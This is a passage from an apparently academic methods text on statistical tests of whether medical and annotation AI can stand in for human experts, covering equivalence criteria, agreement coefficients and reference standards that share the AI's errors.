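The heart study by Tromp, Bauer and colleagues (2022), *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, is the most detailed example of this test. It evaluated software that measures the heart on ultrasound recordings, using 602 recordings from 600 people, 421 with heart failure and 179 without. Three experienced human readers and the software measured 23 quantities, such as the thickness of the heart's walls and the speed of blood flow. No reader saw the others' measurements or the software's. The researchers decided before the study that success would require the upper end of the 95% interval for the IEC to be below 0.25. They used simulation to choose a number of patients that would give 80% power.

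The software met the criterion for all 23 measurements. The estimated IEC ranged from −0.04 for the thickness of the heart's rear wall to −0.81 for the volume of the full left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. The highest upper end of any interval was 0.20.

Tromp and colleagues conclude that the software disagreed with the readers less than the readers disagreed with one another. That is true of all the estimates, but the criterion cannot establish it, because an upper end of 0.20 is compatible with slightly more disagreement. The criterion also has no lower limit, so it tests for non-inferiority. A one-sided test is appropriate for most clinical purposes, because nobody would object to an AI that disagrees with doctors less than another doctor does, as long as it does so by measuring better.

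They also misstate what the coefficient means, writing that an IEC of −0.25 means 25% less variability between software and humans than among humans. By their own formula, it means a 12.5% lower average squared difference and a typical difference only 6% smaller. Elsewhere they say that an IEC of 0.25 corresponds to a 25% higher error variance, which is right if the software is unbiased and its errors are independent of the readers'. The criterion was therefore stricter than their first explanation suggests.

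### What a passing score allows

Passing an equivalence test is little evidence that a measurement is good enough for a patient. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and doctors use it to classify heart failure. The trial that supplied the heart failure patients required an ejection fraction below 40%. The software's limits of agreement with the human readers were −1.2 ± 16.6 points, or about −18 to +15. Differences near those limits can easily put the same heart on opposite sides of the 40% threshold.

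The software passed because the human readers were even less consistent. The paper's figure for their error, 6.7 points, implies that two readers would usually differ by up to 18.5 points. The IEC is about −0.36. The paper gives −0.71 as the upper end of the interval for ejection fraction, but the upper end can't be below the estimate, so that figure probably belongs to the volume of the full ventricle. *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, a tutorial on a closely related coefficient, recommends first calculating how much human readers differ and checking that this is acceptable. If a doctor would not accept a difference of 18.5 points, matching the readers is the wrong goal.

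Newer software has not solved the problem. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2026) describes a system that its developers tested on more than 14,000 recordings. Its ejection fractions were on average 1.8 percentage points lower than the human ones, with limits of agreement of ±14.9 points around that average.

As with a laboratory's total error, low random error can make up for bias. If the software in the 2022 study had read every ejection fraction 5 points too low, its IEC would have been about 0.16, still below 0.25, although the upper end of the interval might have reached 0.25. That shift would move every patient with an ejection fraction between 40% and 45% below the 40% line. A bias of this size is realistic. *Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements* (2025) reported automated ejection fractions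 2 to 6 points lower than manual ones, even though the automated measurements of the heart's volumes varied less.

Some of the disagreement among the human readers came from choosing what to measure. Each reader chose the recording and the heartbeats, while the software picked the recording with the clearest view and, for many quantities, took the mean or median of several beats. Tromp and colleagues acknowledge that these choices could explain why the humans differed more from one another. The comparison is fair for a hospital whose sonographers work this way, but it doesn't show that the software measures a given heartbeat better, or that it would still look better if the sonographers also averaged several beats.

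### Cases without an answer

The software did not always return a measurement, because it had rules for rejecting poor images and implausible results. The coefficient covers only the recordings that the software and all three readers measured. Among recordings that all three readers measured, the software returned a value for 69% to 97%, depending on the quantity, with an average of 88%. The lowest figure was for the speed of blood leaking back through a heart valve. All three readers measured this speed in only 217 recordings, and the software returned it in 149 of those.

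The 149 measurements the software returned are probably easier than the 68 it didn't. From the paper's figures, the IEC for this speed was about −0.5. If the software had been forced to answer all 217, and its average squared difference from the readers on those 68 had been more than about twice the readers' average squared difference from one another, the overall estimate would have exceeded 0.25. The researchers relaxed the filters for three quantities, including this one, and moved all the "low confidence" measurements into the analysis. But low confidence accounted for only 18% of the missing values for this speed. Confusingly, they report that the IEC fell, which by their formula means better agreement, and then cite the result as a reason to keep the filters.

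Returning no answer can be the right behaviour, and human readers also sometimes decline to measure a poor image. But a person then has to measure the cases that the software skips, so the claim should cover the software and that person together. Researchers can test this by using a measurement from a reader outside the panel wherever the software gave none. They should also compare how much the readers disagree on skipped cases and on measured ones. If they disagree more on the skipped cases, the software is skipping the harder ones, and it will save less time than one would expect from the 88%.

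An expert may also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. Omoumi and Obuchowski point out that a new method has to be interchangeable with the old one for every kind of information the old one provides. Their example is the scan for back pain, which doctors also use to check the bone marrow for disease. Similarly, software that matches a sonographer on 23 measurements may not notice other things on the recording that the sonographer could.

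### Closest to everyone

An AI can agree with each expert better than the experts agree with one another without measuring more accurately than they do. An AI trained on many experts' measurements learns to predict their average, which is usually closer to each expert's measurement than the other experts' measurements are.

Suppose every expert measures blurred tumours 4 millimetres too large, because they were all taught to measure them that way, and each also makes an individual random error with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres. Two experts typically differ by 4.2 millimetres. An AI that has learned the typical reading differs from each of them by 3 millimetres, so its IEC is −1, the score an error-free AI would get if the experts shared no error. The AI improves on the experts by removing their individual errors, but it still measures every blurred tumour 4 millimetres too large,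 and the test cannot detect this because the experts make the same error.

Gräfe and colleagues' software learned from more than 12,000 X-rays and the bone ages that radiologists had recorded in their reports, so this explanation of its negative index is plausible. Some researchers have still drawn the stronger conclusion. *Learn2Agree* (2021) trains a model to agree with several annotators, then divides the model's average agreement with them by their agreement with one another. It interprets a ratio above 1 as meaning that the model performs better than the average annotator. But such a ratio shows that the model agrees with the annotators more than they agree with one another, which is what the training was designed to achieve.

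Shrinking measurements toward the average also helps. Consider a program that ignores the scan and gives every patient the average value. Its average squared difference from a reader is the whole variance of the readings, so

IEC = 1 / (1 − ICC) − 2

where ICC is the readers' intraclass correlation. If the ICC is below about 0.55, this program's IEC is below 0.25. In the echocardiography study, the human ICC was 0.40 for the volume of blood pumped per beat and 0.34 for the duration of one of the waves of blood filling the heart. A program that gave everyone the average would get about −0.33 and −0.48 on these, compared with about −0.17 and −0.42 for the real software, as calculated from its limits of agreement. The real software's values did rise and fall with the human ones (the correlations were 0.58 and 0.41), so it was measuring something. But its passes on these two quantities are no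 evidence of that, because a program that measures nothing would probably also have passed.

This program plays the same role as the zero reference in the simulations of survey experiments. For ejection fraction, where the human ICC was 0.76, it would get an IEC of about 2.2 and clearly fail, so the software's pass there is much stronger evidence. Researchers can check in advance which measurements a constant would pass on and leave them out.

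Comparing the AI with a combined reading also exaggerates its closeness in another way. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) scores language models against the median of three experts who rated 1,600 summaries, but sets the human ceiling by scoring each expert against the median of the other two. The paper notes that a median of three is less noisy than a median of two and therefore easier to predict, so a model that reaches the human ceiling has not necessarily matched an individual expert. If the readings were combined by averaging instead, and all errors were independent with a standard deviation of 5, an expert would typically differ from the average of two colleagues by 6.1, while an equally good AI would differ from the average of three experts by 5.8. Comparing the AI with each reader separately, as the IEC does, avoids this problem.

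A more direct approach is to have someone judge the measurements without knowing which came from the AI. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial ejection fractions and could not tell the software's from the sonographers'. They changed 16.8% of the software's values and 27.2% of the sonographers' by more than 5 points. This is stronger evidence for automated measurement than a low IEC, though cardiologists who share the typical reader's habits would also leave typical values unchanged.

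### Outlines instead of numbers

Many medical AI systems draw the outline of an organ or tumour instead of giving a number. In 2025, scientists at the FDA adapted the index to outlines. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, replace the squared difference with a measure of how little two outlines overlap. The Dice coefficient is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so it is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not touch. Their statistic is

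δ = average of (1 − Dice) between the AI and each reader − average of (1 − Dice) between pairs of readers

A positive δ means that the AI's outlines match the readers' outlines less well than the readers' outlines match one another. The method doesn't require an agreed correct outline. It also doesn't require a threshold for a good enough Dice score, which medicine has no accepted way to set.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. With 400 images and two or three readers, it wrongly reported a difference in about 5% of studies, as intended, and almost never missed a true difference of 0.05 or more in the Dice coefficient. They then deformed circles with software that imitates human drawing errors. In this test, the method wrongly reported a difference about 6.5% of the time on average and missed about 7% of real differences, mostly tiny ones.

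They also applied it to lung nodules that four radiologists had outlined. The average Dice coefficient was 0.762 between the radiologists' outlines, and 0.690 between their outlines and those of an AI trained for the demonstration. The difference was 0.072 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.087), so the AI was not interchangeable with the panel. This AI had been trained on the majority vote of the radiologists' outlines on other images. Training on typical readings therefore doesn't guarantee a good score, because the AI still has to learn to reproduce them accurately.

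The extension, *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance* (2026), adds the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are where they differ most. In some simulations, one measure usually missed a difference that the other detected, so the paper recommends using both.

The method's weakness is that its null hypothesis sets δ to zero, so it can show that an AI is not interchangeable with the readers, but not that it is interchangeable. Hu and colleagues chose this form for simplicity and to keep the usual definitions of type I and type II error. They warn that an interval containing zero does not mean the AI and the panel are the same. But they present the method as a way to assess interchangeability, and a developer could easily report a non-significant result as success.

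The result depends heavily on sample size. The interval for the lung data implies that δ varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If an AI's true δ were 0.02, about 80% of studies with 20 images would find no significant difference, while a study with 500 images would almost always find one. Adding a margin would correct this without changing the statistic. With a margin of 0.05, the study with 500 images would show non-inferiority and the one with 20 usually would not. But somebody would have to justify choosing 0.05, and the method was meant to avoid that kind of decision.

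### Which experts set the standard

Another limitation Hu and colleagues name is that they treat the readers as fixed, so the result for lung nodules applies only to those four radiologists. They argue that this is common with small panels and may not be a major concern. In the 2026 paper they add that the readers in such studies are highly experienced annotators who set a benchmark, whereas the readers in most studies of diagnostic software represent its future users.

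That reply is reasonable if every annotator is excellent, but a single poor one can change the result. Suppose three readers and an AI measure tumours with independent, unbiased errors. The readers' errors have standard deviations of 3, 3 and 10 millimetres, and the AI's have a standard deviation of 6. The IEC is then the AI's error variance divided by the readers' average error variance, minus 1. The readers' average is (9 + 9 + 100)/3, or 39.3, so the AI's IEC is 36/39.3 − 1, or −0.08. The AI looks interchangeable with the panel, although the standard deviation of its errors is twice that of the two good readers.

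Researchers can find this problem by comparing each pair separately. The average squared difference is 18 between the two good readers and 45 between the AI and either of them. Replacing the careless reader with this AI would improve the measurements, but replacing either of the others would make them worse. Tromp and colleagues compared the software with each reader separately and report that it was equivalent or superior to each of them. Such checks can't show how the AI would compare with readers outside the study. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study in which an AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. It therefore treats the AI as fixed and estimates its agreement with future readers.

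## Replacing one human annotator with an AI

Many tasks produce labels rather than measurements, such as whether a comment is offensive, which of two summaries is better, or what emotion a face shows. Often there is no answer key to check these labels against. Researchers usually ask several annotators to label the same items and treat their agreement as evidence that the labels are meaningful. They can then test an AI much as cardiologists tested the heart software, by replacing one annotator with it and checking whether the group still agrees about as well as before.

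### Krippendorff's alpha

The share of items on which annotators agree is a poor measure, because people who label at random also agree sometimes. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, which for simple categories is how often two annotators give the same item different labels. D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as much as they would by chance.

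Suppose two annotators give the same label to 82% of comments. If half of all labels are "offensive", random labels would differ 50% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.50, or 0.64. If only 10% of labels are "offensive", random labels would differ 18% of the time, and alpha is zero. In that case, the 82% agreement is no evidence that the annotators are responding to the comments. For ordered ratings, such as one to five stars, a version of alpha counts a four-star gap as a worse disagreement than a one-star gap.

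### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare a language model with each annotator separately in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher must know which annotator gave each label.

The researcher first sets aside one annotator, say Anna, then scores her and the model on how well they match the remaining annotators on each item. For categorical labels, the score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. The model's advantage probability is the share of items on which it scores at least as high as Anna, and Anna's is defined the same way, so ties count for both.

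Suppose that, on 100 items, the model does better on 10, Anna does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The model's advantage probability is 0.85 and Anna's is 0.90. The researcher subtracts an allowance, ε, from Anna's figure because the model is cheaper and faster. The null hypothesis is that the model's probability is no higher than Anna's minus ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled, and 0.2 when they are experts. This allowance is a non-inferiority margin, and it decides the result in this example, where the p-value is about 0.16 if Anna is a crowd worker and about 0.002 if she is an expert.

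The researcher repeats this for every annotator, which gives the model several chances to win by luck, so the test uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to keep the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% or less. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of annotators it beats, is at least 0.5. With three annotators, it must beat at least two, which happens only if two of the p-values are below about 0.018 or all three are below about 0.027.

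Counting wins has an advantage over comparing averages, because a model can beat the human average while losing to most of the people. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

The cost allowance is harder to defend. It is largest for experts, whose labels people presumably pay more for because mistakes matter more. Suppose there are two possible labels and two experts agree on 90% of items. When they agree, a third expert gives the same label 95% of the time and a model does so 80% of the time, so the model disagrees with them four times as often as the third expert does. When the two experts disagree, the model and the third expert always tie, because each matches one of them. The third expert's overall lead is therefore 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.135,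 which is within the allowance of 0.2. With 500 items, this model would usually pass.

Calderon and colleagues varied ε on ten datasets, using models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on almost every one when it was above 0.3. The researchers accept any value a study can reasonably justify and recommend smaller ones when annotators agree poorly.

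Ties can also let a model pass without telling good summaries from bad ones. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving every summary the top score would pass, since it would tie on nearly all of them. Mistral, a small open model, did pass on consistency, although its scores across all the qualities rated had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. To address this, Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

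The result also applies only to the question the annotators answered. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed when rating colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A dermatologist who relied on a single verdict for the whole dataset would miss this difference.

The test has no upper limit, so a model can pass by agreeing with people more than they agree with one another. Passing therefore does not mean that the model is indistinguishable from people. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applied the test to labels describing the inner workings of language models. On one task, pairs of people had an average Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.29, while the model and a person had 0.44, and the model beat all three annotators.

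On another task the model agreed with every annotator on every item, and the paper concludes that it is "statistically indistinguishable" from them. Every item is then a tie, so the standard error is zero and the model passes with any positive allowance. But the annotators labelled only 29 items, and perfect agreement on so few is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about one in ten.

### The Statistical Turing Test

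*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalence test instead. Its "Statistical Turing Test" needs two separate groups of people who labelled the same items. The researcher calculates alpha for one group, then replaces each member in turn with the model and recalculates alpha each time. Two one-sided tests (TOST) show whether the average alpha after replacement lies within a margin of the original. The margin is the difference in alpha between the two human groups, multiplied by a fraction the researcher chooses, such as 0.5.

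They tested GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets. It passed on MovieLens, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), and failed on PolitiFact, where crowd workers had judged whether politicians' statements were true (p = 0.155). They conclude that models can replace people more easily for matters of taste than for judgements that need knowledge.

The p-values don't support this conclusion, because the standard error appears to be wrong. He and colleagues measure uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing items at random with replacement many times and recalculating alpha for each draw. The spread of those alphas already estimates how much alpha would change with different items. But their formula multiplies this spread by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), and they describe the sample sizes as B₁ and B₂, where B is their symbol for the number of draws. On that reading, the standard error shrinks toward zero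 as they make more draws, even without new data.

Suppose replacement changes alpha by 0.02, the margin is 0.025, and the bootstrapped alphas have a standard deviation of 0.04. The same data then give very different results.

| Bootstrap draws | Standard error | Larger p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.0080 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.003 |

He and colleagues found that the p-values on MovieLens tended to fall as they raised the number of draws from 50 to 500. They describe this as greater stability, but a valid p-value would level off as the number of draws grew. A better standard error is the standard deviation, across draws, of the difference between the two alphas.

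The PolitiFact result has further problems. Replacing people with the model barely changed alpha, from 0.098 to 0.100, while the margin averaged 0.034. But the margin's standard deviation was 0.030 over ten repetitions of the analysis. The reported p-value is the average of those ten, so a few repetitions with a margin near zero could have caused the failure by themselves.

As a control, He and colleagues also replaced people with random labels. These clearly failed on MovieLens (p = 0.505), but on PolitiFact they came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than GPT-4o mini did. Each group had 43 people, so replacing one with a random labeller removes only about 2/43, or 5%, of the group's agreement. A test with so little assay sensitivity can't show whether the model is a good fact-checker.

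### AltRA-Test

Both of these tests need to know who gave each label, and they need the same people to label many items. Crowd workers often label only a few items each, and many datasets leave out their identities. Omar and colleagues, who include all three authors of the alternative annotator test, designed AltRA-Test for this situation. It needs only three or more human labels per item and one label from the model. The procedure is:

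1. Draw items at random with replacement, as many as the dataset contains.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels, and make a second panel by replacing one of them with the model's label.
3. Calculate alpha for the all-human panels (R_h) and for the mixed panels (R_m).
4. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).

The last term is the margin, which equals 10% of the human disagreement (1 − R_h), so it is 0.04 when alpha is 0.6 and 0.01 when alpha is 0.9. Larger panels have a smaller margin, because replacing one label out of ten changes alpha less than replacing one out of three. The researcher repeats the four steps several hundred times, and the model passes if the final figure is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. Extra repetitions don't make it easier to pass, because the test works directly with the spread of the difference.

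Allowing a panel of three to disagree 10% more after a model replaces one person is equivalent to allowing the model to disagree with a person 15% more often than two people disagree with each other. The panel contains three pairs, and the model belongs to two of them. Let h be how often two people disagree, and f how often the model disagrees with a person. If the model uses each label as often as people do, the replacement changes the panel's average disagreement from h to (h + 2f)/3, which is below 1.1 × h as long as f is below 1.15 × h. The heart ultrasound study allowed a similar increase, 12.5% in the average squared difference.

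This rule works well only when people agree. The table shows what it implies for a task with two equally common labels, assuming each item has a right answer and everyone's errors are independent. A model whose accuracy exceeds the figure in the last column will pass if the study has enough items.

| Human alpha | How often a person is right | Accuracy above which a model can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
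| 0.9 | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| 0.6 | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| 0.4 | 81.6% | 74.5% |
| 0.2 | 72.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.1 | 65.8% | 44.5% |

In the last row of the table, a model that tossed a coin would pass. By the same arithmetic, a model that labels at random can pass whenever human alpha is below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues found similar results in simulations, where random labels passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, in 6% to 12% of runs when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. They therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. That threshold rules out random labels, but the table shows that a model that is right 60% of the time could still replace people who are right 72% of the time.

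A fixed margin does not remove the problem. In one of the 20 datasets, which contains ratings of synthetic speech, human alpha was only 0.05. With their best prompts, all seven audio models passed AltRA-Test on it, and six passed the alternative annotator test. When listeners agree this little, a model has almost no signal to match, so the passes mainly show that the ratings are noisy. Human alpha was below 0.2 in five of the datasets.

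### How well AltRA-Test works

Omar and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated annotators, for whom the right label was known. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, as did about 1% of the less accurate ones. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate models passed. The pass rate for less accurate models was low partly because the number of items was limited. In one condition, the model was only slightly less accurate than the people, and its effect on agreement was smaller than the margin. It passed 8% of the time, but by the researchers' theorem, that rate would approach 100% as the number of items grew.

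They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). When each model used its best prompting method, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose among up to five methods using the same items on which they tested the model, which gives a model just short of the margin several chances to pass by luck. A research team using the result should choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

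Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. All 11 text models passed when rating restaurant reviews from one to five stars, but none passed when rating how lonely the writer of a text seemed, a task on which people's alpha was 0.90. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method.

The strongest check used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known correct labels. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can separate better annotators from worse ones, but people's alpha on these photographs was 0.88, where the margin is very narrow. The check doesn't show how well the test works for offensive language or irony, where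 alpha is closer to 0.2 and the margin is wide enough for much weaker models to pass.

For those tasks, the choice of test can determine whether a model passes. The alternative annotator test and AltRA-Test could both be used on 94 combinations of model and dataset, and they agreed on 68. Their totals were nearly equal, at 42 and 44 passes, but they often passed different models. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alternative annotator test. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the alternative annotator test. Neither dataset has an answer key, so nobody can say which test was right. Researchers should at least choose the test before they see the results.

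### When higher agreement is a failure

Replacing a person with the model raised the panel's alpha in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. This happens when the model disagrees with people less often than they disagree with one another (f < h).

A model that replaces one human annotator can raise agreement by making fewer mistakes. If people are right 90% of the time on a task with two equally common labels, their alpha is 0.64. Replacing one of three people with a model that is always right raises it to about 0.75. But a model can also raise agreement on a question that has no right answer. Suppose 70% of people find a joke harmless and 30% find it offensive. Two people chosen at random give the same answer 58% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer matches a random person 70% of the time, though it has made no fewer mistakes than anyone else. Calderon and colleagues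 prove that a model that always gives the majority's label has a perfect advantage probability.

The higher agreement is welcome if a project needs one label per item, but not if it studies the disagreement itself (see the first section). A sociologist who wants to know how much people differ over jokes would lose the 30% with each label the model supplied, and a non-inferiority test can't detect this loss.

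In EQ-AltRA-Test, the two-sided variant for such studies, the model passes only if the panel's alpha changes by no more than the margin in either direction. Omar and colleagues warn that the margin must be chosen again for this version. With the 10% margin, the pass rate for better models dropped from 98% to 3%. Most of that drop is intended, because a better model differs from the human annotators.

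The upper limit also makes the test much harder to pass. With a margin of 12.5%, a simulated model exactly as accurate as the people passed in only 7% of runs with 100 items (the number recommended for the one-sided test), 36% with 200, and 52% with 300. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the model differs from people unless the study is large.

Passing EQ-AltRA-Test is also limited evidence that a model reproduces human disagreement. Alpha is an average over all items, so it could stay the same if a model raised agreement on some items and lowered it equally on others. A model that gives each item one label can't show that people were split 70 to 30 on it. Omar and colleagues leave to future work a test that compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers. Researchers could obtain the model's distribution by asking it the same question many times.

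### Minority viewpoints

Annotators sometimes disagree because different groups of people see the same material differently. Calderon and colleagues point out that in hate speech annotation, a single sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, often identifies what the others miss. Replacing that person with a model that labels as the majority does removes the most informative label.

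Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each with its own right answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed AltRA-Test, sometimes even when it was a little less accurate than the people it replaced. When the larger group dominated, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it was more accurate by that group's own standard. The test is meant to find the shared judgement, so this is correct behaviour, but it means a pass is no evidence that a model represents everyone.

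If the data record which group each annotator belongs to, researchers can run the test within each group. Omar and colleagues did this with the dataset on chatbot safety, in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations. They defined 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one also failed in two other groups.

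The researchers conclude that separate tests reveal a misalignment that pooling hides. The evidence for this is weak because the three models missed the threshold only slightly, and failing a non-inferiority test does not show that a model is worse. A model that must pass 13 tests is also likely to fail one by chance. In eight of the 13 groups, people's alpha was below the recommended minimum of 0.2. Alpha within the groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for everyone combined. If the groups held clearly different views, people would agree noticeably more within them than across them, so most of the disagreement must have other sources.

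Whether Gemma is a suitable replacement depends on the purpose. Omar and colleagues also ran the Statistical Turing Test on this dataset. Gemma, the only model that had passed in every group, failed this test because it raised the panel's agreement above the upper limit. It passed a version without that limit. A company that wants labels acceptable to all 13 groups would choose Gemma, while a researcher studying how people differ over safety would have reason to reject it.

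Many datasets don't record who the annotators were, so separate tests aren't possible. Omar and colleagues note that choosing items with varied labels is no substitute, because the variety could come from either a minority viewpoint or careless labelling. Calderon and colleagues suggest changing the scoring instead, such as by giving more weight to items that a single annotator flagged, or to annotators from the groups most affected. Either change requires someone to decide, before seeing the model's labels, whose disagreement counts as information.

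## When errors are shared

If an AI and a radiologist each misread one scan in ten, they are equally accurate whether they misread the same scans or different ones. Comparing their average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether they make the same errors. The error correlation, r, measures how closely their errors are related. It is 0 when one rater's error on a case gives no information about the other's, and 1 when two equally accurate raters always err together. How shared errors affect a claim of equivalence depends on whether the AI shares them with the reference standard, with other copies of itself, or with the person who checks its work.

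### When the reference makes the same mistakes

In the earlier example of limits of agreement, a radiologist and an AI each measured tumours with random errors that had a standard deviation of 5 units. The limits were ±13.9 because the errors were independent. If the errors are correlated, they partly cancel when one measurement is subtracted from the other, and the standard deviation of the difference becomes √(5² + 5² − 2r × 5 × 5). At r = 0.5 this is 5, and the limits shrink to ±9.8, the same as for an AI that makes no errors. At r = 0.8 they shrink to ±6.2. With a tolerance of ±8, the AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the radiologist's would pass, while an AI that makes no errors would fail.

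Something similar happens with right-or-wrong answers when the reference is sometimes wrong. The AI loses a mark if it is right where the reference is wrong, and gains one if it makes the same mistake. The result depends on how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

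Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors are independent, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right on 80% of cases, and the reference is right on 90%.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the reference wrong | AI's measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 74% |
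| 0.25 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2% | 86% |

The true accuracy is 80% in every row. The measured accuracy is too low when the AI shares less than half of the reference's errors and too high when it shares more.

Errors shared by the AI and the reference can produce a false finding of equivalence, because the human baseline is scored against the same reference. A human expert who is right on 80% of cases, and whose errors are independent of the reference's, would score 74%. An AI that is right on only 75% would also score 74%, and so appear equal to the expert, if its errors had a correlation of about 0.15 with the reference's.

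The same pattern occurs in diagnostic testing. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that an imperfect reference commonly makes a classifier look worse than it is if their errors are independent, but can make it look much better if the errors are strongly correlated. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test finds 80% of patients and the reference test finds 50%. If the two tests err independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their errors among patients have a correlation of 0.4, measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because the calculation excludes the patients the reference misses, and the new test is disproportionately likely to miss those patients too.

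Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth in dental X-rays. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the software analysed, and one study didn't make its reference clear. When researchers compared X-rays of human cadavers with the tissue itself, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the diseased sites and a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. If a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, the software and the human reader will both miss it, and the study will count their agreement as a correct answer.

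One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another study, the reference was a three-dimensional scan that two specialists read without seeing the software's results, and sensitivity was 47.9% for the software and 65.3% for clinicians. The studies differed in their patients and size (the first had only 20 X-rays), so the reference may not explain the whole gap. But a claim that the software matches clinicians would have to hold in the second study, where its sensitivity was 17 points lower than theirs.

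Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate how sensitive software would be if it imitated a human reader. Suppose the reader finds 27% of the disease, and the software flags 90% of what the reader flags and 2% of what the reader does not. The software's sensitivity to the disease would be 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%. Real software might do worse, or it might do better by noticing signs that readers ignore, but a study that uses the readers as its reference cannot show which.

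An AI can also share errors with the reference because it helped create that reference, a problem called incorporation bias. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of software that reads animal X-rays, in which the majority opinion of the radiologists and the software itself counted as the correct answer.

The reference may even be another AI, since companies often use one language model to grade another. The grader will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large Qwen model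 graded a small Qwen model and a larger Llama model. It judged the small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and the Llama model right on 67%. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

### Repairing the reference

Statisticians have formulas that correct a test's measured accuracy for known errors in the reference. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two of them in simulations. When the test's errors were independent of the reference's, the better formula recovered the true accuracy, although it could give impossible results, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when the disease was very rare or very common. Both formulas failed when the errors were dependent, unless the dependence was slight.

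The choice of formula can change the conclusion. In one clinical example, doctors compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. The cell test's sensitivity was 65% without correction, 50% with one formula and 89% with the other. The formula that gave 89% did better in the simulations, but its result is right only if the cell test and the biopsy err independently.

Latent class models instead treat the truth as unknown and estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often each combination of results occurs. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independent errors biased the estimates, though they were still much better than those obtained by treating an imperfect test as perfect. The paper recommends a model that allows the tests' errors to be dependent among patients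 who have the disease, even when researchers are unsure that any dependence exists, because this reduces precision only slightly.

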